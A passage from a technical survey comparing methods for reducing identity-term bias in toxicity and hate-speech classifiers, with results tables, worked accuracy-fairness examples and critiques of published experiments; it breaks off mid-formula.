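Giving extra weight to stereotypical texts, a more selective kind of weighting, also had little effect on gender bias. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) tested BERT and RoBERTa on three collections of tweets and comments, but did not report attribution. They measured demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference between the shares of template sentences flagged before and after swapping the gender words. The weighting changed this measure by between −0.3% and +1.1%, mostly within the variation between runs.

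The placeholder's score is the same in every row because the classifier receives the same token for every listed term. Swapping one listed term for another therefore can't change the output, so individual unfairness is zero by construction. But the classifier can still use the fact that a text mentions some identity, as it did in the placeholder experiment by Garg and colleagues. Whether the placeholder becomes a cue probably depends on the list, because many common, mostly harmless terms would dilute the association that comes from words such as "gay". A mean near zero could also result from positive scores in some comments cancelling out negative scores in others.

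Deleting the terms only from the training data is less reliable. Zayed and colleagues tested a method that removes all gender words from the data, and demographic parity changed by between −2.0% and +0.2%. They must have kept the words in the test sentences, because otherwise the two versions of each sentence would have been identical and parity would have been perfect. The classifiers therefore still responded differently to words they had never seen with a toxicity label, probably because of pretraining.

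### Rebalancing and swapped copies

Wang and colleagues compared six conventional methods on BERT. Group balancing gives each group the same number of training comments, and group-class balancing also balances toxic and harmless comments across the groups. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of the comments with the groups swapped and the labels unchanged. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Causal debiasing looks for features whose link to the label stays stable when the identity terms change. The sixth, attention-entropy regularisation, is discussed later in this section.

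All columns except the last two concern race. Accuracy is a percentage, and lower values are better in the other columns.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy disparity | FPR disparity | FNR disparity | Individual unfairness, race | Individual unfairness, gender | Individual unfairness, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Group balancing | 79.25 | 3.10 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 | 0.42 | 2.01 |
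| Group-class balancing | 78.00 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| CDA | 76.83 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 78.53 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 | 0.52 | 1.51 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Causal debiasing | 78.80 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 | 0.48 | 2.10 |

No method improved every measure. Causal debiasing removed the accuracy disparity for race and had the lowest false negative disparity, but it raised the false positive disparity and individual unfairness.

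Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Another comparison in the same paper gives ordinary BERT an individual unfairness of 3.64 for race instead of 3.17. A third, apparently of the same classifiers, implies 4.50 for group balancing, 3.05 for group-class balancing and 0.55 for CDA. Group-class balancing therefore looks worse than ordinary training in one set of runs and better in another, but CDA greatly lowers individual unfairness in both.

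Surprisingly, group-class balancing did not help more with race. Every comment in this training data names a group, and after balancing, the group's name alone no longer predicts the label. If skewed counts were the only cause of the bias, individual unfairness should have fallen sharply. The remaining bias may come from pretraining or from the contexts in which each group appears.

CDA was the only method that lowered individual unfairness in all 24 of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, which covered BERT and RoBERTa, two training set-ups, two datasets and three categories of group. Group-class balancing lowered it in 16. Zayed and colleagues found that CDA raised demographic parity for gender by 0.8% to 2.2% in all six combinations of model and dataset they tested.

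CDA doesn't necessarily lower attribution. Suppose "Muslim" adds 1.5 to the logit of a harmless sentence and "Christian" adds nothing. After training on swapped copies, both might add 0.75.

| | "Muslim" | "Christian" | Average | Change from a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CDA | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| After CDA | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Individual unfairness disappears, but average attribution stays the same and the score for "Christian" rises. Every training comment in Wang and colleagues' experiment names a group, so nothing in the data trained the classifier to remove an effect shared across groups. They ranked these classifiers by average attribution but did not publish the scores, so a fall in attribution under CDA can only be inferred.

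The false negative disparity for race also rose from 10.04 to 18.45 with CDA. With two groups, the disparity is the gap between them, so the share of toxic comments the classifier missed was 18 percentage points higher for one group than for the other. The same happened in all four BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on Civil Comments. After CDA, their false negative gaps were between 15.9 and 20.4 points and their false positive gaps between 5.9 and 6.4.

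The similar false positive gaps suggest a common cause in the test comments. Once a classifier treats both groups' names alike, any remaining gap must come from the other words, and comments about Black people and white people probably differ in how openly they express abuse. Before CDA, uneven reliance on the names may have hidden part of this difference. The false negative disparity rose in all four classifiers only for race, and in one of them by less than half a point. It fell in three classifiers for gender and in two for religion. In the BERT classifier from the table, it fell from 11.98 to 7.57 for gender and from 30.90 to 24.12 for religion.

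Wang and colleagues also tried to debias prompted language models without training, by telling them not to rely on stereotypes or biases about the relevant category. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered individual unfairness from 2.55 to 2.02 for race, from 2.41 to 1.83 for gender and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The instruction helped in all 18 combinations of three models, two datasets and three categories. However, asking Qwen3-4B to imagine a world without racial bias raised individual unfairness for race to 2.98. The published results don't show whether attribution to identity terms fell under either prompt.

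### Ensembles and adversaries

Another group of methods is meant to stop the network from using a known cue. Zhou and colleagues tested an ensemble in which a simple classifier receives only the suspect features, such as counts of listed words, while a RoBERTa classifier receives the whole text. They trained the two together, so the simple classifier accounts for what the listed words can predict, which pushes RoBERTa toward learning other features. They then discarded the simple classifier.

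The method reduced false positives for swear words but not for identity terms. With a list that covered swear words, slurs and identity terms, the false positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 44.6%, but on tweets with non-offensive mentions of minority groups it rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. Zhou and colleagues could not build an ensemble for identity terms alone, because a classifier that saw only those terms was right 63% of the time. Only 4.4% of the training tweets contained an identity term. These results measure errors, so they don't show whether attribution changed.

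Adversarial training acts on the network's internal representation of the text. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, attached four small classifiers to one BERT encoder. One predicts toxicity. The other three predict whether the text mentions any identity, which of five categories it belongs to (such as religion), and which of 24 identities it is (such as Muslim). The encoder's weights θ change at each step according to

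$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial J_{\text{tox}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_1 \frac{\partial J_{\text{any}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_2 \frac{\partial J_{\text{category}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda_3 \frac{\partial J_{\text{identity}}}{\partial \theta} \right),$$

where each *J* is the error of one classifier and η is the step size. A positive λ reverses the usual update, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the identity harder to predict. Meanwhile, the identity classifier keeps training to predict it. A negative λ makes the encoder learn the information instead. Schäfer and colleagues wanted the encoder to keep the fact that a text mentions a group but lose which group it is, so they set λ₁ to −1 and the other two to 0.25.

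Each classifier was trained on 100,000 Civil Comments and tested on about 43,000 others. The table gives the F1 scores. In the third row, the scores for any mention and for the category come from the predictions for the 24 identities.

| Training | Toxicity | Any mention | Category | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Masking of words linked to identities | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
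| Adversary on identity only | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Encoder learns mentions | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Encoder learns mentions, adversaries on category and identity | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The adversaries did not harm toxicity detection, while masking lowered F1 considerably, perhaps partly because the masking program removed 751 word types, including "world" and "europe". But the combined method in the last row removed only some of the identity information that learning about mentions had added, so the encoder held no less of it than after ordinary training. The adversary on identity alone reduced identity information from 0.07 to 0.05. Even this is weak evidence of removal, because an adversary can fail when the information remains in a form that a single layer can't extract.

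To test performance on unfamiliar groups, Schäfer and colleagues removed every comment about religion from the training data. F1 on comments about religion was then 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.59 with the identity adversary and 0.58 with the combined method. They ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Their evidence on attribution is LIME scores for seven sentences, two of which they altered to name a new target. In the harmless examples, the ordinary classifier put most weight on words such as "black", "gay" and "transgender", and the corrected classifier spread the weight over other words. But they chose the five unaltered examples from cases where the corrected classifier did better, and three of them were false positives that it had fixed. Fixing a false positive would usually come with a lower score on the identity term, whatever happened in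 the rest of the data. A proper test would average the scores over all harmless comments that name a group.

An adversary of this design may not lower attribution much even if it succeeds completely. If the encoder can't represent which group a text names, swapping the groups can't change the output. But the encoder can still represent that the text names some group, which helps predict toxicity because 61% of the toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 40% of the harmless ones. As with CDA, every group's name could then add the same amount to the toxicity score.

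### Attention entropy

Most of the methods so far need either a list of identity terms or labels for the groups a text mentions. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, use neither. They observe that when a network overfits to a word, the word's internal representation may draw on little besides the word itself, so they make every word's representation draw on more of its context.

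The breadth of attention is its entropy. If *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* in one layer, then

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i^{(\ell)},$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, ℓ runs over the layers and α sets the strength. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one position and highest when every position gets the same weight. The minus sign in the loss means that training rewards high entropy. The sum covers every token in the text, so the method needs no word list and can act on terms that no developer thought of.

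The term has less force than it appears to, because Attanasio and colleagues average the attention weights over the parallel heads and then apply a second softmax (the function that turns numbers into shares adding up to 1), which evens them out. In a text of 20 tokens, the highest possible entropy is 3.00. If all of a word's attention goes to one position, the second softmax leaves that position with only 13% of the weight, and the entropy is 2.95. Training can therefore change each *Hᵢ* by at most about 0.04, and the term's effect depends heavily on α.

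The method was compared with plain BERT and the SOC penalty on identity terms. One dataset has English texts labelled for misogyny, another has Italian texts labelled the same way, and the third has English tweets with several kinds of hate. For Italian, the SOC penalty used a machine-translated word list. The AUC column shows how well the classifier separates hateful from harmless template sentences that mention the same term.

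| Data | Training | AUC, templates | F1 for hate, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | Plain BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| | SOC penalty | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| | Attention entropy | 80.1 | 70.8 |
| Misogyny, Italian | Plain BERT | 47.3 | 83.6 |
| | SOC penalty | 45.5 | 81.7 |
| | Attention entropy | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Mixed hate, English | Plain BERT | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| | SOC penalty | 56.2 | 86.2 |
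| | Attention entropy | 74.3 | 91.9 |

The English misogyny result is the most persuasive, since the AUC rose by nine points with no loss in F1. On the AUC measure most sensitive to false positives, the SOC penalty did slightly better, at 76.6 against 75.2, though its results varied much more between runs. The other two collections provide weaker evidence. All the Italian AUCs are below 50, which is worse than guessing. In the mixed collection, 88% of the texts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would reach an F1 of about 94.

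Attanasio and colleagues also show an advantage of methods that do not need a list of identity terms. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list SOC uses, SOC's AUC on the English misogyny templates fell from 78.1 to 68.6, below that of plain BERT.

Later tests of attention-entropy regularisation were less favourable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with BERT, it lowered individual unfairness from 3.17 to 2.95 for race, left it almost unchanged for gender and raised it from 1.27 to 1.58 for religion. Across all their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, it lowered individual unfairness in 1 of 12 comparisons on Civil Comments, with one tie, and in 6 of 12 on Jigsaw. Zayed and colleagues found that, with BERT, it lowered demographic parity for gender by 3.3% on tweets and 1.5% on Wikipedia comments. Demographic parity changed by less than half a percent in the other four cases.

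Zayed and colleagues argue that broader attention helps only when the wider context contains fewer stereotyped words than the narrow one. To test this without changing the trained weights, they multiplied the scores inside the attention softmax by a factor β, which spreads attention out when it is below 1 and concentrates it when it is above 1. They chose the β that gave the highest demographic parity on validation data while lowering AUC by less than 3%. Spreading attention worked best for BERT on all three datasets, with β between 0.3 and 0.5. For RoBERTa, concentrating it worked best on tweets (β = 4) and Wikipedia comments (β = 9).

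None of these experiments compares attribution to identity terms before and after the change in entropy, and there is no strong reason to expect this attribution to fall. A classifier that averages word embeddings gives each word equal weight, so its entropy is as high as possible. It can still flag a harmless text because the embedding of "Muslim" points strongly towards toxicity.

The method may also act mainly on words other than identity terms. Attanasio and colleagues listed the ten words with the lowest attention entropy in each ordinarily trained classifier, which they consider the most overfitted. The list for English misogyny was mostly insults and sexual terms, along with "shut", "stupid" and "trying", and "girls" was the only neutral name for a group.

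### Pruning the weights behind false positives

*BiasWipe* (Mamta, Chigrupaatii and Ekbal, 2024) uses Shapley values to edit a trained classifier. It computes them for the network's weights instead of for the words.

1. Collect harmless template sentences that contain an identity term and that the classifier wrongly flags, such as "hug lesbian".
2. Make a copy of each without the term, which leaves "hug".
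3. Estimate the importance of every weight for both sets of sentences.
4. Subtract the second importance from the first, and set the *k* weights with the largest difference to zero.

The method needs no retraining or access to the original training data. Mamta and colleagues applied it to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments. They report less bias, measured by false positive and false negative equality differences, without a loss of ordinary performance.

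Pruning has a more direct link to attribution than rebalancing, because it removes the weights whose importance depends most on the identity term. The term's effect should therefore fall in sentences like those used to choose the weights, but a fall in other sentences is only inferred from the method's design. The bias measures come from the same family of templates as the sentences that guide the pruning, so they can't show how far the effect extends to real comments. The method selects weights using only false positives, so it could also remove weights that the classifier needs to recognise "I hate lesbians" as hateful. Mamta and colleagues also compute Shapley scores for the words in a sentence. Averaging the identity term's scores separately over harmless and hateful comments, before and after pruning, would show whether the classifier relied on the term less in one kind of comment or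 both.

### A method that uses the identity term

In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) object to making classifiers pay less attention to identity terms, because the terms can be useful evidence. They give BERT two extra features: whether the comment contains an identity term and how subjective the comment is. They reason that an attack on a group usually expresses an opinion, while many false positives state facts, as in "men and women are segregated in mosques".

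A public text-analysis tool supplies the subjectivity score, from 0 to 1. In all four collections examined, correctly flagged comments with identity terms were generally more subjective than wrongly flagged ones. The tool is imperfect and would give a low score to hostile claims presented as facts. Even so, the new classifier's F1 was up to 2.43 percentage points higher than plain BERT's and up to 1.91 points higher than that of BERT with a SOC penalty, and it produced fewer false positives than plain BERT. Adding the SOC penalty to the new classifier made it worse.

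If the method works as Zhao and colleagues intend, the classifier relies on identity terms at least as much as before, but uses them differently in factual and opinionated comments. False positives can then fall without a lower attribution score, and comparing debiasing methods by average attribution alone would rank this one too low.

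## What does lower reliance cost in accuracy?

A classifier that stops using an identity term loses any information the term provided about the labels. This lowers accuracy if the term also predicts the labels of the test comments, and raises it if the association existed only in the training data. Published results vary accordingly: Liu and Avci measured no loss from their attribution penalty, while the constant penalty of Cai and colleagues lowered F1 by 3.7 points.

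### A numerical example

Suppose there are 2,000 ambiguous comments, half of which contain an identity term, and no other words in them indicate whether they are toxic. Of the comments with the term, 60% are toxic, compared with 20% of those without it. A classifier that uses the term is most accurate if it flags every comment containing it and passes the rest. A classifier that ignores the term cannot distinguish between the comments. Since 40% are toxic overall, it is most accurate if it passes them all.

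Now suppose a website deploys both classifiers, and only 10% of its ambiguous comments with the term are toxic. The other comments are as before.

| Toxic share of comments with the term | Classifier | Accuracy | False positives | Missed toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (training data) | Uses the term | 70% | 400 | 200 |
| 60% (training data) | Ignores the term | 60% | 0 | 800 |
| 10% (deployment) | Uses the term | 45% | 900 | 200 |
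| 10% (deployment) | Ignores the term | 85% | 0 | 300 |

If *p* is the toxic share of the comments that contain the term, using the term changes accuracy by *p* − 0.5, so it helps only when more than half of these comments are toxic. Ignoring the term will lower accuracy by 10 points on a test set with the same skew as the training data, although it would raise accuracy on the website by 40 points.

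Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit a website. If missing a toxic comment is *c* times as bad as a false positive, using the term is better on the training data when *c* is above 2/3, but in deployment only when *c* is above 9.

Most real comments contain other clues, so the overall loss in accuracy is usually much smaller. If 5% of test comments are this ambiguous, a 10-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by half a point. Label errors can also make the loss look larger than it is. Suppose that, of the 600 comments labeled toxic, annotators mislabeled 150 because they mention a group. Measured against the correct labels, ignoring the term raises accuracy from 62.5% to 67.5%.

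### A reversal with real comments

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, created this kind of shift by selecting comments from Civil Comments for two training sets and a test set. Of the comments about a particular group, 80% were toxic in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. In every set, half the comments were toxic and half were about the group.

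They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty when the best classifier differs between the two training sets. This discourages the model from using features whose link to toxicity varies between the sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Group | Same skew, ordinary | Same skew, IRM | Reversed skew, ordinary | Reversed skew, IRM |
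|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points when the test data had the same skew as the training data, and raised it by 5 to 10 points for three of the four groups when the skew reversed. It removed only part of the reliance. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier unaffected by the skew would reach about 80% on the reversed data. They also found that the IRM classifier used comment length as a cue, so its better results are not evidence that it learned to recognise abuse. The reversal was also more extreme than would occur on most websites, since the comments that did not mention the group went from mostly harmless to 90% toxic.

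*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which a fairness constraint in training recovers the best possible model for the deployment data. It also describes cases where the constraint worsens performance on that data.

### The word-removal curve

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* tested how removing identity terms affects a logistic regression classifier trained on Gab, whose only input is which words a post contains. It removed random subsets of the 25 listed terms, from none to all of them, with five repeats at each size. Removing more terms led the classifier to flag fewer *New York Times* articles as hate speech, but also made it worse at detecting hate on Gab.

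The published precision, recall and accuracy imply the following counts at the two ends of the curve.

| | No terms removed | All 25 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Gab posts detected, of 372 | 211 | 194 |
| Harmless Gab posts flagged, of 1,214 | 125 | 161 |
| F1 on Gab | 59.6 | 53.4 |
| News articles flagged, of 12,500 | 3,049 | 1,285 |

Removing the group names cut false positives by more than half on the news articles but raised them by 29% on Gab, probably because hate speech is harder to tell from general hostility without those names.

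The drop in F1 also depends on the training data. For the same kind of classifier trained on Stormfront, removing the ten terms listed for that forum raised news accuracy from 66.8% to 81.3%. That gain was about the same as on Gab, but F1 fell by only 1.3 points.

Choosing terms at random probably makes the trade-off look worse than it has to be. Some terms cause many false positives and contribute little to detection, and a developer could remove those first. There are more than five million ways to choose 12 of the 25 terms, and the best choice could do much better than the average of five random ones.

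### Penalties built on different attribution methods

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of attribution penalties. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with a penalty on the average attribution of the identity terms in each text, computing attribution with attention, attention flow, gradients, input times gradient and occlusion, among others. Occlusion was more sensitive to the penalty strength, so they tried five values from 0.002 to 0.01 for it. For the other methods they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They also simplified occlusion by masking all the identity terms in a text at once.

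To choose among the strengths, they calculated the harmonic mean of accuracy *A* and fairness on validation comments:

$$H = \frac{2A(100 - U)}{A + (100 - U)},$$

where *U* is one of four measures of unfairness: the disparity in accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate, or the average individual unfairness. They made a separate choice for each measure and averaged the results over three runs.

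The penalties consistently reduced the false negative disparity. For gender they also considerably reduced the accuracy disparity, and for race they reduced individual unfairness. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and a gradient penalty raised it for gender. Input times gradient and the attention-based methods gave the best overall balance between reducing bias and preserving accuracy. Penalizing only five pronouns instead of the full list of gender words reduced bias slightly less but preserved accuracy better.

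The selection rule limits how much a chosen penalty can lower accuracy. For race, ordinary BERT had an accuracy of 78.97 and an individual unfairness of 3.64, which gives *H* = 86.8. A classifier with no individual unfairness would need an accuracy of at least 76.7 to match that score. If the validation results are similar, a penalty that lowers accuracy by more than 2.3 points can't score higher than ordinary training. Small losses in the published results are therefore partly a consequence of the rule, and stronger penalties may have lowered accuracy much more.

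Wang and colleagues also think the rule explains why they got better results than Dimanov and colleagues (2020), who chose their settings by accuracy alone. That is plausible, because choosing by accuracy favours penalties too weak to change much.

Choosing the penalty strength separately for each measure makes the penalties look more useful than they would be on a website, which has to use one classifier for every measure. The strength that gives the lowest false negative disparity may leave individual unfairness high.

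### The integrated gradients results

Wang and colleagues report integrated gradients results only for race on BERT. The L1 penalty uses the absolute values of a word's scores across the dimensions of its embedding, and the L2 penalty uses the L2 norm of those scores. Each row shows the penalised classifiers chosen for that row's measure. Lower unfairness is better. Ordinary training has an accuracy of 78.97.

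| Measure | Unfairness, ordinary | Unfairness, L1 | Unfairness, L2 | Accuracy, L1 | Accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 78.55 | 77.85 |
| False positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 | 78.55 | 77.71 |
| False negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 | 77.98 | 77.85 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 | 78.37 | 78.09 |

The false negative disparity fell greatly and individual unfairness fell a little, but accuracy dropped and the other two disparities grew. The loss of accuracy is small, between 17 and 50 of the 4,000 test comments. The rise in the false positive disparity is more concerning, because wrongly flagged comments are the main harm these penalties are meant to reduce.

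Wang and colleagues describe the balance between accuracy and fairness as good for both the false negative disparity and individual unfairness. Their combined score, *H*, supports this only for the false negative disparity, where it rose from 84.6 to 86.8 with the L1 penalty. For individual unfairness, *H* fell from 86.8 with ordinary training to 86.7 with L1 and 86.6 with L2.

Two pairs of entries are also suspicious. The accuracy disparity equals the false positive disparity with the L1 penalty (both 3.34) and the false negative disparity with the L2 penalty (both 3.42). Two different disparities would rarely agree to two decimal places, even if the same classifier was chosen twice, as it may well have been. If these are copying errors, the L1 improvement in the false negative disparity still stands, but the L2 improvement is doubtful.

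### Hybrids with almost no individual unfairness

Wang and colleagues also combined a penalty on input times gradient with changes to the training data. The table shows individual unfairness on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows results for the penalty without changes to the data.

| Category and penalty | Group balancing | Group-class balancing | Swapped copies (CDA) | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
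| Race, L1 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 1.473 |
| Race, L2 | 2.162 | 2.110 | 0.210 | 2.760 |
| Gender, L1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.553 |
| Gender, L2 | 0.308 | 0.546 | 0.368 | 0.639 |

All twelve hybrids had lower individual unfairness than either of their parts, and with the L1 penalty it almost disappeared. But the results don't include accuracy for any of the hybrids. A classifier that gives every comment the same score has zero individual unfairness and no disparity in false positives or false negatives.

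A working classifier can also have near-zero unfairness. Deleting the identity terms removes all sensitivity to swaps between listed words, and the resulting classifiers still detect a good deal of hate. But the size of the drop is odd. For race, group-class balancing alone left an individual unfairness of about 3.0 and the L1 penalty alone left 1.5, but the hybrid of the two left less than 0.0005. The classifier's output may have become nearly constant, or the hybrids may have used a much stronger penalty.

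The harmonic mean, *H*, might not have excluded a constant classifier, one that passes every comment. Adragna and colleagues report that about 28% of the comments about Black people in Civil Comments are toxic. If the share in the race test is similar, a constant classifier would have an accuracy of 72 and *H* = 83.7, which is below the 86.8 of ordinary training. For gender the margin is much narrower. Ordinary BERT had an accuracy of 88.05 and an individual unfairness of 0.66, so a constant classifier with an accuracy of 87.6 would have a higher *H*. That accuracy is possible because only about 11% of all comments in the collection are toxic. The hybrids' recall, or the spread of their scores, would show whether they still detect abuse.

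### Why some experiments find a trade-off and others don't

When few comments are toxic, plain accuracy can stay high even if a classifier misses more of them. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic comments caught and the share of harmless comments passed. A classifier that never flags anything scores only 50% on this measure.

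The choice of fairness metric can matter as much. Surana compared ordinary training of DistilBERT with two methods that account for both the group a comment mentions and the comment's label. Reweighting gives rare combinations of group and label more weight, and Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps raising the weight of the combinations with the highest loss. Neither result includes attribution, so the experiment shows how changing the classifier's behaviour affects accuracy, not how lowering its attribution scores on identity terms does. Every row of the table except the first gives results for comments that mention white people.

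| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| AUC, harmless comments with the group against abusive ones without | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| AUC, abusive comments with the group against harmless ones without | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Extra errors at a threshold of 0.5, in percentage points | 19.9 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

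Both methods improved the AUC for harmless comments about all eight groups tested, and lowered the AUC for abusive comments wherever there were enough of them to measure it. The AUC within each group did not change, so the methods mostly moved comments about a group down the ranking relative to other comments, without better separating the harmless ones from the abusive ones. Surana calls this a genuine trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But a site that removes comments above a fixed threshold would see no benefit for comments about white people, because the error gap grew slightly and some harmless comments now received extremely high scores.

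Debiasing can also affect toxic and harmless texts differently. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on copies of texts with the groups swapped and tested them on short phrases such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by an identity term. After this training, swapping the term changed the output less than before for harmless phrases but more for toxic ones, so a test using only harmless phrases would show just the improvement.

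Most of the experiments that report a small loss of accuracy use test data with the same skew as the training data, where the loss should be largest according to the numerical example. The news articles have the opposite problem, since they contain almost no hate speech for a classifier to miss. Neither test alone measures the loss on a website where some comments about a group are hateful and most are not. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli tested hate speech classifiers across four platforms and concluded that different kinds of misleading words need different treatment if a classifier is to be both fair and robust on new data. A single figure for the accuracy lost by removing a list of words would hide the differences between these kinds.

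The same debiasing method can lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on how strong the penalty is. On Gab, only the strong version of the SOC penalty lowered F1. A penalty can leave accuracy unchanged as long as the classifier can replace the identity terms with equally good cues, but accuracy falls when those cues run out.

Baldini and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly with different random seeds. They measured unfairness with equalised odds, comparing comments that mention a topic with comments that don't and taking the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Across runs of DeBERTa-large, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who picks the most accurate run therefore leaves fairness largely to chance. Comparing one ordinary run with one debiased run could also show a large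 fairness improvement with no loss of accuracy, even if the debiasing method did nothing.

Differences between models also show that high accuracy doesn't require unequal treatment. Wang and Song tested four prompted models on HateCheck, and all had a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966. But changing only the identity term changed the decision on between 0.9% and 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, depending on the model.

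The claim that there is no trade-off is therefore best supported for weak penalties on classifiers that relied on identity terms more than their accuracy required. It doesn't show that a developer can remove all reliance without losing accuracy. The evidence for a trade-off is strongest when the test data share the training data's skew, and it provides little evidence about accuracy on a site without that skew.

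### Drawing a frontier

The result from a single penalty strength can't show whether a debiasing method is good or its setting was just well chosen. An accuracy-fairness frontier avoids this problem by showing the best fairness that a method reaches at each level of accuracy. To draw it, researchers train classifiers at many penalty strengths, plot accuracy against fairness, and drop every classifier that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. One method is clearly better than another only if its frontier is higher at every level of accuracy. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much accuracy the user will give up.

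Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show how much the choice of a single point matters. They compared four debiasing methods on a task that predicts people's occupations from biographies. INLP repeatedly removes the directions in a text's representation that reveal the group, and the other three are forms of adversarial training. For each selected classifier, they calculated the distance to the ideal point, where performance *P* and fairness *F* are both 1:

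$$D = \sqrt{(1 - P)^2 + (1 - F)^2}.$$

The table shows the distance on test data, multiplied by 100, for classifiers selected on validation data by five of the seven rules tried. A lower distance is better.

| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness at least 5 points better | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
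| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy at most 10 points worse | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one rule. Han and colleagues therefore propose comparing the area under the whole frontier, where DADV narrowly leads A-ADV. Because this area also counts fairness at levels of accuracy that nobody would accept, they suggest limiting it to the acceptable region, which a developer has to define beforehand.

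The published Gab results for BERT form a rough frontier if F1 measures accuracy and news accuracy measures fairness. The weak SOC penalty beats ordinary training on both measures, and the strong SOC penalty beats word removal and occlusion on both. That leaves only the two SOC classifiers on the frontier, at almost equal distances from the ideal point (about 34.8). A developer would choose the weak penalty for the best detection, or the strong one if avoiding false positives mattered most. But the results cover two strengths of SOC and only one of occlusion, so a weaker occlusion penalty might also have reached the frontier.

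The comparison should include ordinary classifiers with different decision thresholds, because raising the threshold also lowers false positives but reduces recall. It should also include methods that adjust only the output. Baldini and colleagues tested one that transforms a finished classifier's scores to equalise error rates. For BERT on Jigsaw, it lowered the equalised odds gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08 within minutes, and in one case it halved the gap with a 2% loss of accuracy. This method leaves the network unchanged, so the network's internal reliance on identity terms doesn't fall. If an attribution penalty can't achieve a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than these methods, its advantage must lie in how the classifier reaches its decisions.

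Random variation can distort a frontier, because keeping only the best points favours lucky runs. With DeBERTa-large, a frontier drawn from single runs would include the seed with a gap of 0.11 and leave out the one with 0.30. Researchers should average several seeds at each strength before discarding any points, and then measure the remaining classifiers on new test data.

They can also calculate the frontier for other toxic shares without training anything again. If *p* is the toxic share of the comments that contain an identity term, accuracy on these comments is

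$$A(p) = p\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - p)(1 - \text{FPR}),$$

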